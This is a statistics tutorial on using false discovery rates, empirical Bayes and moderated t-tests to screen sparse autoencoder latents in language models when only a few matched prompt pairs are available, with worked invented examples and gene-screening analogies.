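# Local false discovery rates for screening interpretability features measured on few prompts

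## The screening problem and why a handful of prompts makes it hard

In large-scale statistics, which deals with thousands of tests at once, the local false discovery rate (lfdr) is the probability that a tested item has no real effect. Statisticians devised it for genetics, where one experiment measures thousands of genes and only some of them respond to the treatment. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have a similar problem. They measure thousands of internal quantities of a language model on two sets of prompts and want to know which ones really differ between the sets. Often they have only a few prompts, and the standard tests work badly with so few.

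### What researchers screen, and why

A language model turns every token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into long lists of numbers, its activations, with a fresh list at each layer. A single number on such a list seldom has a readable meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

a ≈ b + h1 d1 + h2 d2 + … + hM dM

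Here a is the list of n activations and b is a fixed offset. Each d is a fixed direction, also a list of n numbers, and each h is a strength that is either zero or positive. The SAE computes new strengths for every token. Its training rewards a sum close to a and penalises non-zero strengths, so nearly all of them are zero. A latent is one direction together with its strength. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses that word to distinguish the learned directions from the concepts a model supposedly represents. "Feature" is a looser term for any quantity that can be read from a model's activations, most often the strength of one latent.

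McDougall and colleagues released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with widths from 16k (16,384 latents) to a million. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, released SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models. The SAE for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 maps 4,096 activations to about 64,000 latents, of which only 50 or 100 are non-zero at any token. One latent in the Qwen suite is active on Chinese text. When a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the team found that this latent was strongly active. They suppressed it, and the Chinese disappeared from the answer. People look for latents because of results like this.

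Nobody can read through 64,000 latents by hand, so the search usually starts by comparing two sets of prompts. The researcher collects prompts that have some property and prompts that lack it, averages each latent's activation over each set, and subtracts. The latents with the largest differences become the candidates. *Qwen-Scope* describes this as one of the two main ways to find latents for steering, which means pushing a model's activations along a latent's direction to change what it writes. The comparison and the cutoff vary between papers. One baseline in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) keeps the latents with the most extreme mean differences. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares how often each latent is active and keeps the top 300. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) cut 2.1 million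 latents to 1,000 by comparing a model before and after extra training. The screen should produce a shortlist in which most of the differences are real. Even a real difference does not prove that the latent drives the behaviour, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*

The cleanest version of the contrast uses pairs of prompts matched except for the property under study. For example, one prompt might ask a maths question, and its partner might ask the same question with the user's own wrong answer attached. For each feature, the difference in activation between the two prompts is one replicate. The estimated effect x is the average difference over n pairs. Its standard error s is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of n, and it measures how far x would typically move if the researcher drew other pairs.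 The true effect θ is the mean difference over the whole population of such pairs, and a feature with θ = 0 is a null feature. Even when the prompts are carefully matched, x is never exactly zero for a feature that is active at all, so the screen has to separate real effects from chance differences.

### P-values and the false discovery rate

The textbook way to do this is to divide the estimated effect by its standard error, t = x/s, and convert t into a p-value, the probability that a null feature would have a |t| at least as large as the one observed. A p-value of 0.001 means that one null feature in a thousand would have a |t| at least this large.

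That is strong evidence for a single feature, but not for one picked out of 16,384. If all of them were null, about 16 would reach p ≤ 0.001 and about 819 would reach the usual threshold of p ≤ 0.05. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) points out that a search through 32,000 SAE latents can turn up hundreds of apparent correlates of sentiment, most of them false.

The oldest remedy is to require that, with high probability, the list contain no errors. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the cutoff by the number of tests, which is safe but very strict. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of null items among those flagged. If R features make the list and V of them are null, the FDR is the expected value of V/R, counted as zero when the list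 is empty. They named screening as a natural use. A screen is followed by a confirmatory phase, which can tolerate some false leads but becomes a waste of effort if most of them are false.

Their rule, the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure, is short:

1. Choose a tolerated rate q, say 10%.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest rank k at which the p-value is no greater than q × k/m.
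4. Flag the k features with the smallest p-values.

With a cutoff c on the p-value, we expect at most m × c null features to pass by luck. If r features pass in total, then m × c/r is a cautious estimate of the share of them that are null. BH picks the largest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below q. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that, for independent tests, this keeps the FDR at or below q times the share of tested features that are null, and therefore at or below q.

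Benjamini and Hochberg worked through a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons. The fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095, was for the difference in mortality. The Bonferroni threshold at 5% is 0.05/15 = 0.0033, which only three comparisons meet, so mortality fails. The BH threshold at 5% for the fourth-ranked comparison is 0.05 × 4/15 = 0.013, so mortality passes. The BH threshold rises with the number of convincing results, so BH finds more than Bonferroni when there are many real effects.

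### What few prompts cost

The number of prompts hasn't mattered so far, because a p-value means the same thing however many prompts were used to compute it. But the number of prompts does affect how large t must be to reach a given p-value.

If the researcher somehow knew the true standard error σ of a feature, the ratio x/σ would follow the normal bell curve for a null feature, and a ratio of 3.29 would give p = 0.001. In practice s stands in for σ, and s is itself an estimate. With n pairs it rests on ν = n − 1 degrees of freedom, so four pairs leave only three. Such an s can miss badly. If the differences follow a bell curve, s from four pairs comes out below half of σ about one time in seven. When s is too small, t is too large, even though nothing unusual has happened to x. The t-distribution, which replaces the bell curve when s replaces σ, allows for this with heavy tails, and the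 tails are what cost so much:

| Prompt pairs | ν | \|t\| needed for p = 0.001 | \|t\| needed by a lone real feature among 16,384 (BH at 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12.9 | about 71 |
| 8 | 7 | 5.4 | about 12 |
| 16 | 15 | 4.1 | about 6.8 |
| noise known | – | 3.29 | about 4.5 |

The last column covers a single real feature in a 16k dictionary. With nothing else on the list, k is 1, and the p-value must be at most 0.1/16,384, or about 0.000006. The required ratio is 4.5 under the bell curve, not much above 3.29, because the curve's tail drops off quickly. With three degrees of freedom, the tail shrinks only like 1/t³, so t has to grow tenfold to make the p-value a thousand times smaller.

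A real effect ten times its true standard error is very clear by any ordinary standard, and if the noise were known it would pass almost every time. With four pairs, it reaches |t| = 71 only about 0.4% of the time, when s happens to be a small fraction of σ. In this setting, passing depends more on getting a small s by chance than on having a large effect.

The BH cutoff is strictest when only one feature passes. If 164 features pass together, it loosens to 0.001 and the middle column of the table applies. Even then, a feature measured on four prompt pairs must reach |t| = 12.9, which is very high. Ignatiadis and Sen (2023), in *Empirical partially Bayes multiple testing and compound χ² decisions*, write of screens in biology that with few degrees of freedom the t-test "may have almost no power", where power is the chance that a test detects an effect that exists.

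When prompts are easy to get, using more of them is the right solution. Going from four pairs to eight lowers the hurdle for the lone feature from 71 to 12 and also shrinks σ. With hundreds of prompts, ordinary tests can find many features. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, compared failed and successful runs over 300 prompts, and 146 of 24,576 latents passed a correction stricter than BH. But well-matched pairs can be slow to write, and some behaviours appear in only a few known prompts. Ignatiadis and Sen list similar reasons for small samples in biology, where specimens are scarce, each run costs money, and the screen is often a cheap first pass before a proper experiment.

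### The two-groups model

A t-test on one feature doesn't use the information from the other 16,383 features, which were measured in the same way. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) sets out the simplest way to use that information.

Start by putting each feature's result on a common scale. Efron converts t into a z-value, the number that would have the same p-value (and the same sign) under the bell curve. For a null feature z then follows the standard bell curve, whatever the number of prompts. Now suppose that every feature belongs to one of two groups. A share π0 of them are null, and their z-values have density f0, here the bell curve. The remaining 1 − π0 have real effects, and their z-values have some other density f1, usually more spread out. The z-values of all features together then have the density

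f(z) = π0 f0(z) + (1 − π0) f1(z)

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a feature is null once its z-value is known:

lfdr(z) = π0 f0(z) / f(z)

The local false discovery rate is the density of null features at z divided by the density of all features at z.

With thousands of features, the analyst can estimate f by smoothing the histogram of all the z-values and doesn't have to guess f1. Efron illustrates this with a prostate cancer study of 6,033 genes, seventeen of which had z-values between 3.1 and 3.3. If 93% of all genes were null, the bell curve would put 2.68 null genes in that range, so about 2.68/17, or 16%, of the seventeen are false leads. Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes, because the analyst estimates the prior information from all the cases together and then applies Bayes' rule to each.

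The lfdr is closely related to the FDR, because averaging it over all the features beyond a cutoff gives the false share among them. BH can therefore be read as a Bayesian rule that roughly requires this average to stay below q, with π0 cautiously set to 1. Features that barely pass the cutoff are more doubtful than the list as a whole. In the tails of the prostate data, Efron puts the lfdr at a given z at about twice the average beyond it. The lfdr of each feature is therefore more useful than the average for someone deciding which latent to spend a week on.

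Neither figure shows whether the list is complete. In the prostate study, a null share of 93% implies that about 422 genes had real effects, but only 51 genes had an lfdr of 0.2 or less. The rest were mixed in with so many null genes that reporting them would have meant reporting many false leads too. Efron expected a rerun of the study to yield another list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the first. The study included 102 men, counting both patients and healthy men, which is far more than four replicates.

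The term "local false discovery rate" comes from *Empirical Bayes Analysis of a Microarray Experiment* (Efron, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2001), a study about as small as the screens discussed here. Efron and colleagues wanted to know which of 6,810 human genes respond to radiation. Microarrays, glass or silicon chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, gave them four differences per gene between irradiated and unirradiated cells, from two cell lines with two samples each. They estimated f0 from differences between samples that had received the same treatment, which radiation could not have caused, and defined the local false discovery rate as the ratio above. They also tried several ways to combine the four differences into one score. The plain t-statistic, which they called "disastrous", performed worst, and no gene reached a 90% probability of a real effect with it.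 When they added a constant, taken from the standard deviations of all the genes, to the denominator of t, 106 genes did. The constant is a crude way of sharing information about noise across genes, and it helped by keeping tiny standard deviations from producing huge scores.

### Three features

Three invented features make the difficulty concrete. Each comes from a screen with four prompt pairs, so ν = 3 for all of them.

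| Feature | Estimated effect x | Standard error s | t = x/s | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.1 | 15 | 0.0006 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.058 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.009 |

Ranking by difference in means, as in the usual contrast, puts B and C level at the top and A last, while ranking by p-value puts A first, then C, then B. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, none of the three would pass BH at 10% on its own. To pass, A would need about 105 other features with p-values at least as small, and C would need about 1,500.

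The two-groups model alone still ranks A as the least likely to be null, as long as the lfdr falls as |z| grows, which is the usual case. The z-values are 3.4 for A, 2.6 for C and 1.9 for B. Because z depends on the data only through t, which combines x and s into one ratio, a large effect with ordinary noise and a small effect with very little noise can have the same z.

There is a decent case for A. A standard error of 0.1 from four pairs means the four differences have a standard deviation of only 0.2 around their mean of 1.5. Researchers hope to find latents that shift by nearly the same amount in every pair, and a small effect can be real.

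A leads only because its s is small, and s is estimated with just three degrees of freedom. Suppose that A's true standard error is 1, the value estimated for B. Then x = 1.5 is one and a half standard errors from zero, and more than one null feature in eight would be at least that far away. The estimate s comes out at a tenth of σ or less only about 14 times in 10,000, but a 16k dictionary has 16,384 latents, so about 22 of them should have a standard error estimated that far below its true value. Sorting by t moves such latents towards the top.

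Something very similar happened in a real data set that Ignatiadis and Sen reanalysed, which compared two kinds of immune cell at 439,918 sites on the genome with four degrees of freedom. T-tests followed by BH at 5% flagged only one site, which had the second smallest estimated variance of all. They also proved that the t-test's guarantee holds only on average over large and small values of s. Among null units, the chance of passing any fixed p-value cutoff approaches 100% as the estimated variance gets smaller.

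Whether A deserves first place depends on how common a true standard error near 0.1 is among the other latents in the dictionary, and we cannot learn that from the four differences measured on A.

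## Measuring each feature: prompts, effects and standard errors

The other latents can supply that information only if the researcher measures them all the same way. The later steps use two numbers for each feature, the estimated effect x and its squared standard error s², plus the degrees of freedom ν, which are usually the same for every feature. Calculating these takes little arithmetic, but deciding what counts as one measurement is harder.

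### What counts as a replicate

Suppose a researcher measures each latent on four prompts of 50 tokens each, which gives 200 strengths per latent. A standard error that treats these as 200 independent measurements is too small. The tokens of one prompt share a topic, a style and most of their context, so a latent that is strong on one token tends to be strong on others nearby. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, calls this mistake pseudoreplication, Hurlbert's term for counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they were separate units.

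Survey statisticians measure the loss from clustering with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of measurements per cluster and ρ is the correlation between two measurements in the same cluster. Dividing the raw count by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this correction to test prompts that come from shared templates. In the example above, even a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 5.9, so the 200 strengths carry about as much information as 34 independent ones, and the naive standard error is too small by a factor of 2.4. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that the factor can be three or more.

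The simplest fix is to reduce each prompt to one number per latent, such as the strength at the last token or the average over all tokens, and compute the standard error across prompts. Cluster-robust formulas instead keep every measurement and adjust the standard error afterwards. *GYROval* gives a rule of thumb that these formulas need about 50 clusters, so four prompts are too few.

Answers to paraphrases of the same prompt are also not independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the model's answers to them as a single unit. In one of its test batteries, this grouped 195 prompt identifiers into 75 units. For one measurement, treating each row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

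Templated prompts are harder to count because the right count depends on the question. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds 32,000 prompts by putting different words into ten sentence templates. That is a large sample for learning how latents respond within those ten templates, but it is closer to a sample of ten for learning how they respond to English sentences in general. The study accounts for this by choosing features on some templates and testing them on others. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) has 6,684 paired scenarios from 115 templates and clusters its standard errors by template.

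Because θ is a mean over a population of prompts, the researcher has to say which population. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats both test items and their wordings as random draws, so its results apply to all the items and wordings that could have been drawn. Once the population is specified, n is the number of independent draws from it.

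### Paired and unpaired designs

Let d1, …, dn be a latent's differences within the n matched pairs. In symbols, the earlier definitions are

x = (d1 + … + dn) / n

s² = [(d1 − x)² + … + (dn − x)²] / [n(n − 1)]

ν = n − 1

Feature B from the earlier example had x = 3 and s = 1. Differences of 0, 4, 4 and 4 would give these values. Their mean is 3, and their squared deviations add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so s² = 12/(4 × 3) = 1.

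Without pairs, the researcher has n1 prompts with the property and n2 other prompts without it. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes Method for Large-Scale Multiple Testing with Heteroscedastic Errors*, give the standard formulas, where v1 and v2 are the variances within the two sets:

x = mean of the first set − mean of the second set

s² = [(n1 − 1)v1 + (n2 − 1)v2] / (n1 + n2 − 2) × (1/n1 + 1/n2)

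ν = n1 + n2 − 2

Eight unmatched prompts give six degrees of freedom, so reaching p = 0.001 requires a |t| of 6.0. Eight prompts in four pairs give only three, which raises the required |t| to 12.9. Pairing therefore helps only if it reduces noise enough to offset the higher threshold. If the activations of two partners have correlation r, pairing multiplies the variance of x by 1 − r, so judging by these thresholds alone, it is the better design once r exceeds about 0.8. A lower correlation is enough if the analysis also uses information about noise from other features, because the lost degrees of freedom then matter less.

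The unpaired formula assumes that a feature varies equally in both sets of prompts. But a feature can have the same mean in both and still vary more in one, for example if it fires weakly on every prompt of one set and strongly on a few prompts of the other. Pairing avoids this problem because only the variance of the differences matters. Ling, Hong and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Empirical partially Bayes two sample testing*, simulated 5,000 tests with unequal variances, with three measurements in one group and three to nine in the other. With BH set at 10%, the ordinary t-test exceeded the FDR target once the second group had four measurements, and Welch's test, the usual remedy for unequal variances, exceeded it from five. The Behrens–Fisher test kept the FDR low but made almost no discoveries. A researcher who cannot form pairs should at least use sets of equal size.

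The prompts in a pair should also match in length and structure. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put one to five adjectives before a noun and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active without the adjectives became inactive. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that added context and changes of framing alter the set of active latents more than small local edits do. These differences are real (θ ≠ 0), so no statistical test will remove them. If one prompt includes the user's wrong answer to a maths question, its partner should include a right answer rather than end at the question. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* keeps only prompts of equal token length with corresponding words in the same positions. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) partly controls for such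 differences by comparing a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt.

### Templates and topics as blocks

Prompts often come in groups that are looser than pairs, such as several prompts on each of three topics. A linear model can allow for the groups:

activation = level of the topic + effect of the condition + noise

Ignatiadis and Sen show that any model of this kind, with normal noise of equal variance, yields an x and an s² that the later steps can use. Here x is the fitted effect of the condition, and s² is the residual variance times a constant that depends only on the design. The degrees of freedom are the number of measurements minus the number of fitted coefficients. Their immune-cell data had 10 samples from 3 people and 4 cell types, which leaves 10 − 1 − 2 − 3 = 4 degrees of freedom.

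With 24 prompts on three topics, and four prompts per condition on each topic, ignoring the topics gives ν = 22. Fitting the topics uses two more degrees of freedom but removes differences in level between topics from the noise, which is usually worthwhile. The paired design is the extreme case, where each pair is its own block. Fitting n pair levels and one condition effect to 2n measurements leaves n − 1 degrees of freedom.

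Blocking removes differences in level but doesn't make the result apply to a wider population. Suppose a researcher has twelve pairs, four from each of three templates. Treating them as twelve independent pairs gives ν = 11. Letting each template have its own effect gives ν = 9, and the result then describes the average effect over those three templates. To generalize to other templates, the researcher has to average the differences within each template and treat the three averages as the data, which leaves ν = 2. Writing twelve templates with one pair each would be a better design for this purpose.

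### Checking a published formula

Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, trained SAEs on neural networks that model gene activity in single cells. To find latents specific to one cell type, the paper computes for each latent

α = |μj − μi| − 1.96 (σj/√Ni + σi/√Ni)

and calls the difference significant if α ≥ 0.05. Here μ, σ and N are the mean, the standard deviation and the number of cells in each group. The formula resembles a comparison of x with its standard error, but it has several faults.

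The formula divides both standard deviations by √Ni, but σj should be divided by √Nj. This may be only a misprint, but it would matter a lot if the calculation used it, because comparing one cell type with all other cells involves groups of very different sizes. The formula also adds the two standard errors, but independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Adding them makes the margin up to 41% too wide, which is at least a conservative error.

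The worst problem in the arithmetic is the cutoff of 0.05. That is a common significance level, but α is in units of activation, and the cutoff should be zero. Schuster also uses the measure to compare how open the cells' DNA packaging is, with group means of 0.033 and 0.044. The gap is only 0.011, so α could never reach 0.05, yet the paper calls the difference significant. Based on the paper's reported figures, the gap is more than eight standard errors wide.

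Finally, the cells serve as replicates. Cells from one donor resemble each other much as tokens from one prompt do, so a claim about people in general requires averaging the cells within each donor and then applying the unpaired formulas above to those averages.

### The sampling model

The later steps rest on three assumptions about how x and s² vary when the researcher draws new prompts:

- x follows a normal distribution with mean θ and variance σ².
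- ν s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with ν degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of ν squared independent standard normal variables.
- For a given feature, x and s² are independent.

All three hold exactly if the differences are normal. s² then equals σ² on average, but with ν = 3 its standard deviation is 82% of σ², so it is often far from σ². Independence means that we can't infer from an x that is large by chance whether s² is too large or too small.

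*MixTwice* (Zheng, Mergaert and colleagues, 2021), a method for screening protein fragments, uses these assumptions to compute how probable the observed x and s² would be for every candidate pair of θ and σ². It multiplies a normal density for x by a chi-square density for s², which it can do because x and s² are assumed to be independent. If the densities are wrong, the resulting probability that a feature is null is wrong too.

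### What sparse firing does to t

SAE latents don't fit this model, because a latent is exactly zero on most tokens and a normal distribution has no pile-up at a single value. The encoder computes a score for each latent, its pre-activation, and its last step sets most of these scores to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the two common ways to do this. A JumpReLU SAE keeps the score if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and otherwise outputs zero. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the highest scores and sets the rest to zero.

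In the Qwen SAE described earlier, at most 100 of about 64,000 latents are active at any token. Eight prompts, read at one token each, can therefore activate at most 800 latents. All the others have x = 0 and s² = 0, so their t is undefined. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports average firing rates of 0.44% for latents that reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random start, and 0.18% for those that do not.

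For the latents that do fire, suppose one fires with strength c on k of the n prompts with the property and is silent everywhere else. The differences are k copies of c and n − k zeros, so x = kc/n. The squared deviations add up to k(n − k)c²/n, which gives s² = k(n − k)c²/[n²(n − 1)]. In the ratio x/s the strength c cancels:

t = √[k(n − 1)/(n − k)]

With four pairs, only a few outcomes are possible:

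| Pairs on which the latent fires | x | s | t | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25c | 0.25c | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.50c | 0.29c | 1.73 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.75c | 0.25c | 3 | 0.058 |
| 4 | c | 0 | infinite | 0 |

A latent that fires at strength 100 gets the same t as one that fires at strength 0.01. The third row is feature B, whose differences are 0, 4, 4 and 4. In practice, the strengths in the last row would never be exactly equal, so s would be small but not zero, and the latent would look like feature A.

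Adding pairs helps only slowly. A latent that fires on all but one of n pairs has t = n − 1, so with eight pairs it reaches 7, well short of the 12 required when only one of 16,384 features is real. With sixteen pairs the threshold is about 6.8, and the latent has to fire on at least 13 of them to reach it. A latent that fires on only one pair has t = 1 however many pairs there are.

The other assumptions fail as well. In the first row of the table s equals x, so the two are strongly dependent, and the distribution of s² is far from a scaled chi-square. For example, if a latent fires at a constant strength on 5% of prompts with the property and never on their partners, then with four pairs s² is zero about 81% of the time and at least five times σ² the rest of the time. Under a scaled chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a value that large would occur about once in 800 tries.

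### How firing varies across paraphrases and latents

A latent can miss prompts it should fire on. Recent studies have measured how often this happens using sensitivity, the chance that a latent fires on text similar to text that activates it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts resembling each latent's activating examples. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for SAEs with a million. Individual latents ranged from 0 to 1. Among 1,347 latents that scored well on interpretability, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts and 23 on no more than a fifth. Bad test texts don't explain the misses, because human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

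In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases to measure the sensitivity of latents in TopK SAEs. In their widest SAE for GPT-2, a small older model, common latents (active at least half the time) had a sensitivity of 0.956. Rare latents (active 0.5% to 5% of the time) had a sensitivity of 0.585, which fell to 0.467 on a second collection of texts. Most misses happened near the cutoff. Latents whose scores only just made the selection dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above the cutoff. In one case, an SAE that keeps the top 128 latents lost one when a meaning-preserving paraphrase moved it from 128th to 155th.

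Sensitivity measured on one SAE is a poor guide to sensitivity on another. Rare latents reached about 0.65 in Gemma 2 and more than 0.9 in Qwen2.5. Tian and colleagues found higher average sensitivity when more latents were allowed to be active, but Huang and colleagues found lower sensitivity among rare latents. Huang and colleagues also averaged the model's activations over each text before applying the SAE, which most screens don't do.

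Still, these figures roughly indicate how much noise differs between latents. If a latent fires at constant strength on a share q of the prompts with the property and never on their partners, the standard deviation of its differences is √[(1 − q)/q] times their mean. That is 0.25 for q = 0.94, 0.84 for q = 0.585 and 2 for q = 0.2. The latent with q = 0.585 has only a 12% chance of firing on all of four independent prompts with the property. Real noise also includes variation in firing strength, which Tian and colleagues leave to future work.

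### Bringing the data closer to the model

The most direct remedy is to measure the pre-activation, before the threshold sets it to zero. Bolik and colleagues looked at latents that had been active in earlier layers and became inactive when adjectives were introduced. On the noun, about 80% of these latents had pre-activations near zero and few were strongly negative, so the threshold had turned a modest decline into a complete loss of activation. In a TopK SAE, a latent can drop to zero with its own score unchanged, because other latents' scores rose above it. Pre-activations are weighted sums of the model's activations, so they vary smoothly and their differences are likely to be much closer to normal.

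Using pre-activations changes the θ being estimated. A latent whose pre-activation moves from −3 to −2 between conditions has a nonzero θ, but it is inactive in both conditions and contributes nothing to the SAE's output. A reasonable compromise is to compute x and s² from pre-activations, but only for latents that activate on some of the prompts.

Averaging activations over the tokens of a prompt also reduces the number of zeros, since a latent has many chances to fire. But a latent that fires at strength 10 on one token in 50 averages only 0.2, and the average depends on the length of the prompt. Averaging suits latents that track a topic or a style better than those that respond to a single word. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, records only whether a latent fired anywhere in the text, on the grounds that nobody understands the strengths well.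 That works with 1,033 survey responses, but with four pairs every difference would be −1, 0 or 1, and t could take only the coarse values in the table.

Logarithms help when a latent fires at uneven strengths. Zheng and colleagues mention differences of log-transformed measurements as a typical x. For activations, log(1 + a) is convenient because it maps zero to zero. If a latent fires at strengths 2, 3, 4 and 40 and its partners are silent, the raw differences give t = 1.3, because the 40 inflates s even more than x. After the transform, t is 3.3. But the log doesn't change the zeros, and if the latent fires at equal strengths, they stay equal, so t still depends only on k and n. Ignatiadis and Sen note that biologists have spent years finding the right preprocessing for each measuring technology. SAE activations have no comparable tradition yet.

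Another option is to keep the chi-square form and correct ν. Zheng and colleagues note that this form is a good approximation for many non-normal distributions in large samples, but that ν then has to be estimated. For a scaled chi-square variable, ν is twice the square of the mean of s², divided by the variance of s². A bootstrap can estimate this mean and variance by repeatedly drawing n pairs with replacement from the observed ones and recomputing s² each time.

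With few pairs, the bootstrap estimate of ν fails for latents that rarely fire, where it matters most. For the latent that fires on 5% of prompts, the true variance of s² corresponds to ν = 0.45, far below the nominal 3. If it happens to fire on one of the four pairs, the bootstrap treats it as a latent that fires a quarter of the time and returns ν = 4. If it fires on none, there is no variation to resample. A usable estimate of ν would require many more prompts or pooling latents with similar firing rates.

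The last remedy is to drop latents that never or rarely fire. Carlson drops those that never fire. If 2,000 of 16,384 latents remain, the |t| that a lone real feature must reach with four pairs falls from 71 to about 35. A latent that fires on only one prompt can be dropped safely because its |t| is 1, too low for a t-test to detect it.

The filter must not use the condition labels. It can count the prompts on which a latent fires across both conditions, because swapping the labels within a pair leaves that count unchanged. Keeping the latents with the largest differences between conditions breaks this rule. It selects null latents whose differences are large by chance, so their p-values are too small. The cleanest option is to filter on firing rates measured on separate text.

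Blind filters can remove features with real effects. *Filtering for increased power for microarray data analysis* reports simulations in which removing genes with low overall variance raised the power of both FDR methods tested. But in the simulations of *Filtering, FDR and power*, filters based on variance or overall signal removed many genes with real effects. For SAE latents, the safest filter is therefore a light one that removes only those with too few firings to be informative. Filtering on s² would do more harm because it would remove part of the spread in noise levels that the next step has to estimate.

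## Estimating how the noise level varies across features

With four prompt pairs, s² is a very rough estimate of σ². If the differences are normal, s² falls between 0.07 and 3.1 times σ² 95% of the time. Feature A's rank depends on which noise levels are common in the dictionary. Measuring more features helps show this, although it doesn't make any single s² more accurate.

### What thousands of variances reveal together

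If every feature had the same σ², the s² values would still differ, but only by the chi-square scatter, whose size we know. Any further spread must come from real differences in noise. This is easiest to see with logarithms, because the assumption that νs²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution then becomes a sum:

log s² = log σ² + log(χ²/ν)

The two terms on the right are independent, so their variances add. With ν = 3, the second term has a variance of 0.935. Suppose that half of the features have σ² = 0.25 and the other half have σ² = 1. The variance of log σ² is then 0.48, and the variance of log s² is 1.415. A researcher who sees only the s² values can estimate the variance of log s² and subtract 0.935 to recover the variance of log σ². With 16,384 independent features, the standard error of this estimate is only about 0.02, even though each σ² remains very uncertain.

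### limma and the moderated t-test

Geneticists have used this idea for two decades. *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression* (Smyth, 2004) turned it into a practical test, which the software package limma implements. According to Ling and colleagues, limma is the de facto standard for microarray data, and its two main papers together have more than 50,000 citations.

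Smyth assumes that the true variances follow a scaled inverse chi-square distribution, which means that

1/σ² ~ χ²(ν0) / (ν0 s0²)

This is a single-humped curve with two parameters. The value s0² sets the typical variance, and ν0 sets how tightly the variances cluster around it. Smyth estimates both from the s² values alone. The spread of log s² beyond what chi-square sampling noise would produce gives ν0, and the average of log s² then gives s0².

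Bayes' rule combines this prior with a feature's own s² into a moderated variance:

s̃² = (ν0 s0² + ν s²) / (ν0 + ν)

The prior acts like an earlier measurement of the feature's variance that gave s0² with ν0 degrees of freedom. The moderated t-statistic is x/s̃, and for a null feature it follows a t-distribution with ν0 + ν degrees of freedom. The prior pulls very small s² values up towards s0², so they no longer produce huge ratios, and the extra degrees of freedom lower the ratio a feature needs to pass the test.

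In the invented screen with half of the variances at 0.25 and half at 1, limma would estimate ν0 at about 5.1 and s0² at about 0.406. The three features from the earlier example then look like this:

| Feature | x | s² | s̃² | Ordinary t and p (ν = 3) | Moderated t and p (ν0 + ν = 8.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 15, p = 0.0006 | 2.9, p = 0.018 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 3, p = 0.058 | 3.8, p = 0.005 |
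| C | 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 6, p = 0.009 | 5.1, p = 0.0009 |

A drops from first place to last. Its variance rises 26-fold, while the variances of B and C change by less than a factor of two.

How far limma departs from the ordinary t-test depends on ν0. If the s² values vary no more than chance alone would make them, limma sets ν0 to infinity and gives every feature the same variance, so the ranking is simply by difference in means. As ν0 approaches zero, the moderated t becomes the ordinary t. Smyth simulated 15,000 genes with four degrees of freedom, 300 of them with real effects, and measured how well each score separated the 300 from the rest (as the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing):

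| True variances | Difference in means | Ordinary t | Moderated t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different (ν0 = 1) | 0.688 | 0.748 | 0.753 |
| Somewhat different (ν0 = 4) | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.759 |
| Nearly equal (ν0 = 1000) | 0.771 | 0.750 | 0.771 |

The moderated t matches or beats the better of the other two rankings in every row. The margins are small, and the test favours the moderated t because the simulated data follow limma's own model. Its main advantage is that the researcher doesn't have to know in advance which of the two simpler rankings to trust.

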